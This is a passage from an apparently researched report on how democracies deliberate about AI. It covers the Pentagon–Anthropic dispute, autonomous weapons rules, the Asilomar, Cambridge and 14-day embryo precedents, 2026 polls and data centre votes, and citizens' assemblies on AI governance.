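The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". If each supplier set its own limits, the rules for using force would depend on which company had won the contract. A future company might also use such a veto to block something most voters wanted, such as weapons for defending an ally.

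On the other side, people are generally free to refuse to help with something they think is wrong, even when they work for a company. Developers also know a good deal about how their models fail. Their case is strongest for uses the law doesn't address. If lawmakers have never considered a use, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to officials in the executive branch. Those officials answer to an elected president, but deciding what the law should allow is the legislature's job.

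These principles conflict less than they appear to in the dispute. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government could then decide how to fight, while Anthropic decided whether to take part. This arrangement works less well when only a few companies make frontier models, because they would come close to having a veto if they all refused. Changing suppliers also takes months, during which soldiers depend on a company that disagrees with their orders. The government could reduce that risk by using several suppliers from the start. Punishing a company for refusing is harder to defend, since a right to refuse is worth little if a company that uses it also loses its other customers.

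A company's refusal also affects only its own products. If the government can buy a similar model without Anthropic's limits, the company avoids taking part, but the public is no closer to deciding whether the use is acceptable.

### Twelve years of UN talks, and the Pentagon's own rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war.

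The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement that nearly all the others want. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three, including Russia, voted against. A year later the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution. The expert group's mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. Any new protocol to the treaty would take effect only six months after 20 countries accept it, so Guterres's deadline will pass without a binding treaty in force.

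The United States has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, which the Pentagon issued in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every target. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, which gives commanders flexibility but makes the standard hard for outsiders to check. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. When the dispute began, Congress had asked for reports on these weapons but had not banned them.

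The directive mainly covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. When software like Maven suggests a target and a person approves it, the laws of war are more relevant. They require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, no matter how it was found, but they don't specify how long a check should take or how old a satellite image may be.

### What deliberation would have had to decide

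For public deliberation to have guided these choices, it would have had to answer several questions by particular dates.

| Question | When the answer was needed |
|---|---|
| May agencies use AI to build profiles of Americans from data they can legally obtain? | By March 2025, when the Pentagon began using versions of Claude made for national security |
| May the government penalise a supplier for refusing a use, or only replace it? | By January 2026, when Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for AI contracts |
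| What must a person check before approving a target that AI suggests? | By 28 February 2026, when the war began |
| May a weapon attack people without anyone approving the target? | Before the military uses such a weapon |

The pacing problem was real for targeting with language models. A six-month citizens' assembly that started when Anthropic won its Pentagon agreement in July 2025 would have reported in January 2026, leaving Congress only a few weeks to act before the war.

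It explains much less about autonomous weapons, which diplomats had been discussing for almost 12 years. Congress also passes a defence bill every year, so it had regular opportunities to set a rule. Governments with advanced armed forces may have preferred not to restrict themselves, in which case more time alone would not have produced an agreement.

Targeting software was not entirely new either. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and in 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's work on it. Google let its contract expire, and other companies took over the work. Congress had almost eight years between the letter and the strike on Minab to decide how people should check what such systems found.

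## Gene splicing and embryo research: earlier technologies that met public deliberation

Gene splicing and embryo research received much more deliberation than AI targeting did. In the 1970s, biologists held off on gene-splicing experiments that many of them were eager to do, and residents of one American city then spent months deciding whether to allow the research. In the 1980s, a British committee proposed a limit on embryo research that many other countries copied. People often cite both cases when arguing about restraining AI, and how far the cases apply depends on why the restraint lasted.

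### The letter of July 1974

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, means joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Biologists usually put the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. In 1971 the laboratory of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people. Berg postponed the experiment.

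Splicing soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described using an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different sources stick together. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) records that someone said excitedly, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

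In July 1974 Berg's group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. Other gene splicing could continue. The group also asked for an international meeting in early 1975, so scientists knew roughly when they would reconsider the pause.

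### What Asilomar settled and what it left out

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists whom Berg had chosen, along with 16 journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and how government agencies might step in. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and only four or five people voted against it the next day.

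The final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, let most research resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at work. At the highest, they needed airlocks, showers and filtered air. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs. The organisers wanted the rules to start strict and scientists to relax them as they learned more.

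The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately kept its agenda narrow. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that the public had to take part in decisions about such research, but the conference never formally discussed it. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) adds that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent.

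The narrow agenda probably let the participants agree in under four days. It also meant they discussed how to splice genes safely without asking what people should use it for. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that the American public debate shifted similarly after Asilomar. In the early 1970s people had argued about whether anyone should re-engineer human beings, but now they argued mainly about escaping germs, regulation and who should have a say.

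The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference. Fredrickson, who became NIH director that year, released full guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, members of Congress had introduced at least twelve bills on the subject by 1979, but none passed. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because NIH could revise them easily. It relaxed them in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm.

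### Nine residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on whether to allow the research at all. Two weeks earlier, a local newspaper had reported Harvard's plans for a new gene-splicing laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park.

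After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by another three months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that the moratorium covered only experiments in the two highest risk categories, so work already under way at Harvard and MIT could continue. It also complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

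The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. A board that mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would turn into a contest for the neutral votes. A board of scientists would not be impartial, because those who knew the subject had mostly taken sides already. He instead chose nine residents:

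- the city's health commissioner, a specialist in infectious diseases and a public health nurse
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a structural engineer
- a former mayor and a former city councillor
- a university specialist in urban and environmental policy
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee

The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Its members met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed, and on 7 February 1977 the council passed the ordinance 9–0, with Vellucci voting for it.

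The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the federal guidelines into law for every laboratory in the city. Laboratories also had to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to find out whether any were living in their workers' intestines. The city banned the most hazardous experiments, set up a permanent committee to inspect laboratories, and could fine violators $200 a day or close them down.

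This is the clearest case so far of public deliberation whose outcome bound the people it concerned. The law came only eight months after the newspaper story, partly because the board could start from the new federal guidelines and the council could enforce its decision. Sullivan picked the members himself instead of drawing them by lot, as a modern citizens' assembly would, so they did not necessarily represent the city's population. But they show that people with no background in gene research can master a technical dispute given enough time.

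The board ended up close to the experts' view. That may be because the evidence favoured the experts, though Cambridge Day also says that scientists who supported the research had the more polished argument. Cambridge had brought in the public, but Sullivan asked the board only whether the research might harm public health, the same narrow question as at Asilomar. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, remembers that some people thought moving genes between species violated "God's law", but the board had no mandate to consider that objection.

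### What the gene-splicing pause cost

Any well-equipped biology laboratory could have broken the 1974 moratorium, since the method was simple and scientists shared the enzymes freely. Most American laboratories, however, depended on NIH grants, which they would have risked by breaking it. The field was also small enough that colleagues would have noticed. Companies had less to lose, but few were ready to do the work. Fredrickson's list of those at Asilomar includes only six scientists from companies or their research institutes.

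Commercial interest was already growing. Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen signed the July 1974 letter, and that November Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. Yi points out that researchers at Boyer's university broke the safety rules during the race to clone the gene for insulin, which suggests that restraint was easier before anyone had a product to sell.

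The original pause delayed some experiments by seven months, and the Cambridge moratorium delayed the riskier ones there by about another seven. The containment rules had a longer effect. In 1978 Gilbert's team took its work on human insulin to Porton Down, a British military research centre, because it needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment, but its attempt there failed. Genentech succeeded that year using artificial DNA, which faced lighter rules. Human insulin went on sale in 1982, so the rules probably affected which team succeeded first more than when patients got the drug.

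The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of gene splicing had not accidentally produced the new epidemic germ that people had feared. Critics can reasonably conclude that the danger was exaggerated, but nobody knew that in 1974, and some of the experiments that would have settled the question seemed dangerous themselves. The geneticist George Church, who was a student in Gilbert's laboratory, told The Harvard Crimson that people had worried too much about accidents and had ignored bioterrorism.

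### Embryo research and the 14-day limit

British deliberation about embryos began after the technology was already in use. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in Oldham in July 1978. IVF was then largely unregulated in Britain, according to *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, an encyclopaedia article. In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, who later recalled that ministers wanted advice on whether to permit IVF at all. But clinics kept treating patients while the committee met and for six years afterwards, and each birth made a ban harder to imagine.

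The committee's sixteen members included doctors, scientists, lawyers, a social worker and a theologian, and they disagreed most about research on embryos. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 Day Rule* explains how they reached a limit. They reasoned that if Britain was going to allow IVF, it needed research to raise the success rate, and that this research needed a legal limit. Warnock thought the law had to be certain, and a limit in days is easier for an inspector to check than one based on an embryo's stage of development, which two biologists may disagree about.

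The choice of 14 days had a biological basis too. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form, appears at about that time. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to regard it as a single individual. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) dates the key decision to 9 November 1983. Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the number to a 1979 American government report, which never became law there.

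The 14-day limit did not resolve the disagreement about when an embryo gains moral status, but it gave people with different views a rule that many of them could accept. Someone who believes an embryo has full human rights from fertilisation will object to research on day 13 as much as on day 15, and three members of the committee opposed all embryo research. Someone who thinks moral status begins with consciousness would set the limit much later.

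The government published the committee's report in July 1984. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents used up the time available for it. Scientists and patients then campaigned for years, while two professional bodies set up a voluntary licensing system. In April 1990, MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. Opponents of embryo research could fairly say that the delay gave researchers time to win, but it also gave MPs time to hear from people who carried inherited diseases or could not have children.

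| Trigger | Rule | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for a pause (July 1974) | NIH guidelines (June 1976) | 23 |
| Newspaper story (June 1976) | Cambridge ordinance (February 1977) | 8 |
| First IVF birth (July 1978) | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (November 1990) | 148 |

Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* explains that for many years nobody could have broken the 14-day limit, because embryos survived in the laboratory for only five or six days. Then in 2016, a British team and an American team kept embryos alive for up to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. No federal law required the American team to stop, which suggests that the rule had become a professional norm as well as a British law.

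The limit now means that scientists can learn little directly about the following two weeks of development. The British regulator has recommended a new limit of 28 days (Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*), which would require a change in the law. Opponents of embryo research feared a moral wrong rather than a physical harm such as an epidemic, so a record of safe research cannot show that they were mistaken. Some will see the proposed extension as the slippery slope they predicted, and others as a society revising a rule after decades of thought.

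### How far the precedents apply to AI

Some people who work on AI see Asilomar as a model. In 2017 AI researchers met at the same conference centre to agree on principles for their field. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace lists the gene-splicing moratorium among many cases in which people held back a useful technology. She cites these cases as evidence against the claim that nobody can resist building something valuable. The precedents of gene splicing and embryo research refute that claim in its general form, but the conditions that helped in the 1970s and 1980s are only partly present now.

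AI most closely resembles early gene splicing in its small number of developers. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they need data centres that are much harder to hide than a flask of bacteria, so a pause in AI training might be easier to check than the 1974 pause in gene-splicing experiments. But a developer that publishes a finished model can't recall the copies.

NIH could withhold grants from a laboratory that ignored its guidelines, but no public funder has similar leverage over AI companies, which get most of their money from investors and customers who usually want better models sooner. The Pentagon has even used its buying power to discourage restraint, by penalising Anthropic for keeping limits. The scientists of 1974 gave up a few months' work and perhaps a chance to publish first, whereas an AI company that stopped alone could lose its customers to a rival. The insulin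 race suggests that voluntary rules can weaken quickly under commercial pressure.

Speed of adoption is probably the largest difference between these technologies and AI. Human insulin went on sale nine years after Boyer's talk, so scientists, NIH and the residents of Cambridge could all deliberate before the public used any gene-spliced product. ChatGPT reached a mass public within two months. IVF is a better comparison because people were already using it when the debate began, but it spread one patient at a time through specialist clinics, which Parliament could later license.

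The biologists could also contain their hazard. Sealed rooms and weakened bacteria let them resume work without settling their deeper disagreements. AI developers can test a model in isolation for dangerous abilities, but they can't learn that way what happens to honesty or autonomy when millions of people rely on the model.

For this reason some scholars see Asilomar as a warning. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that the scientists at Asilomar had defined the problem as one of laboratory safety before other people could say what worried them. If AI companies and their experts did the same, they might agree on how to prevent catastrophic accidents but leave out AI's effects on work, friendship and moral judgement. This argument is compatible with Grace's, since a pause can succeed as restraint and still be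 a poor form of public deliberation.

Cambridge did better at including the public, but its method depended on local control. The council could close a laboratory within the city limits. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council had reactivated the review board that year to study commercial manufacturing. A city council today has no comparable power over a chatbot that its residents use online, though it may be able to refuse permission for a data centre.

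## Polls, data centre votes and citizens' assemblies

The Cambridge residents who judged gene splicing had a council that could act on their decision. Americans have mostly had to express their views on AI in other ways. In 2026 pollsters repeatedly asked them whether AI was moving too fast, and voters in 41 local contests decided questions about data centres. Some governments and companies have also brought randomly chosen people together to discuss AI. These methods differ in how much thought they require and in whether anyone has to act on the result.

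### Five polls on the pace of AI

Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. In each poll, a majority of respondents (55% to 77%) said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Right pace, or keep it | Too slow, or speed up |
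|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | What companies should do about "powerful AI systems" | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | 14% | 5% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 21% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether the use of AI in the US is moving too quickly | 59% | 33% | 6% |
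| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 37% | 7% |

The largest gap, 22 percentage points, is between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls, which asked similar questions less than two weeks apart. Chance is very unlikely to explain it, because the polls' margins of error of 3.5 and 2.5 points give a margin of about 4.3 points for the difference between them (√(3.5² + 2.5²)).

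The wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac's "stop" and "slow down" answers both ended with "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave people a reason to choose them and made the restraint sound temporary. Its other two answers included no reason. Quinnipiac's phrase "powerful AI systems" also sounds more dangerous than CBS's "research and development", which might remind people of medicine.

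The way pollsters find respondents may matter too. Quinnipiac telephones random numbers, while YouGov, which ran the CBS poll, uses people who have signed up to take surveys online. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves such opt-in polls out of his comparison. One opt-in poll suggested that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but the Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. But YouGov also ran the Economist poll, which had the second-highest result in the table. A pollster could measure the effect of the safety clause directly by including it in the question for a random half of respondents.

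People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly, but in the CBS poll only 41% said that companies should slow down or stop. President Trump had rejected that step a few days before the CBS poll, so some Republicans' answers may have reflected their views of him.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In June 2026, Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% did. Another 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. The negative share is almost the same in both polls, while the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. The questions differ in other ways too, but many of the Americans who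 expect AI to do more good than harm evidently have mixed feelings about it. Roser's five surveys, which are mostly different from Hendrix's, all found more negative views than positive ones.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. Pew did not ask about the pace of AI development, but these differences are a reason not to assume that the rest of the world shares the American wish to slow down.

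Polls also let people support several things without choosing between them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and that the same is true of promoting innovation. The poll does not show which they would give up if the two conflicted. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. People may disagree about what those safeguards are and who should decide when they are good enough. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) describes polls as giving only broad indications of how the public might judge particular proposals.

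### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centres.

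In 27 of the contests, voters approved a measure that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. Five of these measures were full bans and twelve were partial bans. In the other 13 contests, the restrictive side won because voters rejected a proposal. The types of question listed in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) include caps on data centres' power use, zoning changes for particular sites and agreements with developers. Some of the votes were only advisory, so officials may ignore the result.

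Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, while five other towns approved outright bans. Ballotpedia counts only three full bans in Ohio, probably because it classifies some measures differently.

The score of 40 to 1 exaggerates how united Americans are. The towns that vote on data centres are usually those where a developer has proposed one or residents have already organised against one, so they are not a random sample. But opposition extends beyond these towns. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres.

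It is harder to tell whether people were voting about AI. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land use. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds energy bills and the economic impact of AI development. The text of the measures points towards local concerns, because a 25-megawatt limit would block a large data centre that stores photographs but allow a small one that runs a frontier model.

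In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls hostility to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". He thinks AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices that they cause, as Anthropic has promised to do, but he expects people to keep opposing data centres until someone has a convincing answer to the threat to their jobs.

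Amodei runs a company that needs data centres, so he may have an interest in attributing complaints about them to something else. Still, if he is right, AI companies have a harder problem to solve than if the complaints are local, because protecting jobs is much harder than paying for electricity. If voters mainly care about bills, water and noise, opposition should fall where a developer pays for the extra power and builds far from houses, whereas if Amodei is right, it should hardly change. Many voters probably have both kinds of reason, and it isn't possible to tell from a ballot which one decided their vote.

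The binding measures give residents more power than a poll does, because developers have to obey them. But they control where a company builds, and have little effect on how fast AI improves unless so many places refuse that companies run short of sites. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, who want AI to slow down can keep a data centre out of Piqua, but the developer may then build it in the next county.

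### How an assembly chosen by lot works

A citizens' assembly gives people more time to think. By November 2021 the OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies and similar bodies that informed public decisions, according to DemNext, an organisation that promotes them.

Organisers usually choose a citizens' assembly's members through two lotteries. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, they wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen households, and about 1,750 people replied that they were willing to take part. A computer then drew 110 of them so that the group matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity, education, region and level of concern about climate change.

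The matching is necessary because a simple lottery can easily miss small groups. If a minority makes up 1% of the population, a random group of 100 people has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none of its members. But about 94% of the households did not reply, and people who give up several weekends for politics may differ from their neighbours in ways that no census records and matching can't correct. A group of 100 is also too small to settle a close question. Even with a perfect random sample, a vote of 55 to 45 would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

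Members first learn about the subject from experts and people with a stake in it, and can question them. They then talk in small groups, with a facilitator who makes sure everyone speaks. Towards the end they write recommendations and vote on them, and the body that set up the assembly replies. Organisers normally pay members and cover their travel so people can afford to come.

On the podcast Denizen, DemNext founder Claudia Chwalisz gave the main argument for choosing assembly members by lottery. Members cannot stand for re-election and need no campaign money, so they have less reason to please donors or think only of the next vote. Voters also cannot remove them, which is why most assemblies only advise.

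### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

In early 2024, Taiwanese internet users saw many fraudulent advertisements, some with deepfakes of famous people recommending investments. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what should be done and invite people to a discussion. On 23 March, 447 people who together mirrored the population met online in groups of about ten. Software moderated the conversations, prompting quiet people to speak and keeping the groups to time.

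The participants strongly supported making online platforms check who was paying for advertisements and holding platforms responsible if they failed to act against fraud. The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July, less than four months later. It requires large platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements, and platforms that do not can be liable for victims' losses. Tang has since said that fraudulent advertisements fell by more than 90%.

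This is the fastest route from an assembly to a law on an AI-related subject, but the assembly was not the only cause. The government already had a programme against fraud and wanted new legislation. Almost nobody defends fraud, so the participants only had to agree on a remedy, not settle a conflict of values. In both respects the case resembles the laws on sexual deepfakes. A one-day meeting might not work as well for a question such as whether children should have AI companions.

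### Consultations run by AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants in the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, voted on short statements on a website and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so the average participant voted on about 38 statements, or 3% of the total. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles and used it to train a small version of Claude.

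About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making the model useful to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list did as well as one trained on Anthropic's in tests of language and mathematics, and it showed less bias across nine social characteristics, such as age and religion.

The experiment showed that a company can train a model on principles chosen by outsiders without making the model worse. Participants voted without discussing the statements or hearing from experts, so it was not full public deliberation. It also had little influence on the models people use. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution. Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People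 A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that a small internal team wrote this constitution with advice from some outside experts.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who has helped to design citizens' assemblies, also describes what other companies have tried. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries together in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and it later held two smaller forums on generative AI. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore advised that programme and says its reach never came close to the company's.

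DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a talk in which Chwalisz pointed out that in all these exercises the companies choose the questions and do not have to follow the answers, and that some companies also filter out people who know nothing about AI. Filtering makes a session easier to run but excludes many of the people who will be affected by AI without ever choosing to use it.

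### The Habermas Machine

Assemblies are small partly because a facilitator can manage only one conversation at a time. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could help, and published the results in *Science* in October 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that political decisions are legitimate when they come from free and equal discussion.

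More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in a series of experiments, usually in groups of five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI system drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them and picked the one that ranked highest overall in those predictions. Members criticised that statement, the system revised it, and the group voted on the result.

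Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements also took account of dissenters' views while still reflecting the majority's. The researchers found similar results in a repeat with about 200 people chosen to mirror the British population.

The 56% result is a narrow win, and the human mediators were participants without professional training. Group members read a statement and replied to it but never spoke to one another, which leaves out much of what happens when people have to explain themselves to a stranger in person. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that rested on a mistake. As in Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot experiment, it is also unclear whether people's views moved closer together because they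 had thought more carefully.

Governments already use AI to summarise what people tell them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives the example of Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. A city could hardly read that many carefully by hand, and it could not easily tell whether the AI's summary was fair.

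### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies said that development might need to slow down. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because each company, and each government behind it, fears that the others will race ahead. Landemore and Tang think rivals would accept pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast AI capabilities advance, if each could trust the others to keep to it.

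Some of that trust could come from embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-like access to a company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. But if the companies hire the evaluators and decide which dangers they look for, a rival company has little reason to believe them, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly as a witness that all sides can trust. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

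If a hypothetical assembly representing humanity had 200 seats shared out by population, India would get about 36, China 34 and the United States 8. Americans might object to having so little say over companies in their own country. People elsewhere could reply that the technology affects them just as much and that they have had no say. Organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate chose its 100 members through a lottery based on where people live, which gave similar proportions.

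The idea has developed over several years. Landemore and Tang wrote with Andrew Sorota in Fortune (2023) that a global assembly on AI could run alongside local ones. As a precedent they cited the Conference on the Future of Europe, which had four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens. Landemore's August essay gives a timetable in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft within months.
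2. People deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, which the United Nations would convene, then approves, changes or replaces the draft. Landemore expects the slower work to take several years.

This order deals with the pacing problem by providing a rough answer early and a better one later. But the early answer comes from the stage with the least deliberation, and companies may have acted on it before an assembly can revise it.

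### What an assembly costs

Climate Assembly UK had 108 members, met over six weekends and cost £520,000, or about £4,800 per member. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019–20 had 150 members, met over seven weekends and cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. The British assembly met from January to May 2020, but its final report came almost 15 months after the assembly was announced in June 2019, partly because of the pandemic.

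A national assembly on AI would therefore probably cost between half a million and five million pounds and take 9 to 15 months. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would grow about 5-fold in 9 months and 13-fold in 15. At the French cost per member, a global assembly of 200 people would cost €7.2 million, and long-distance travel and interpreting might double that. Even €15 million is no more than developers may spend on training a single model large enough to meet the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so time is a greater constraint than money.

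A permanent body would save the months that organisers spend on recruitment. An essay in Tech Policy Press proposes an American council of 100 people who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing and choose between constitutions for AI models. Their briefing would be out of date long before their term ended. An assembly could avoid much of this problem by deciding questions that do not depend on the latest model, such as how much risk of a catastrophe people will accept in return for faster medical progress. Evaluators could then judge whether a model stays within that limit.

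### Who sets the question and who obeys the answer

Most assemblies cannot enforce their recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them, and the members later rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. According to a March 2025 essay in Tech Policy Press, few experiments in deliberation on AI have had a realistic plan for dealing with power.

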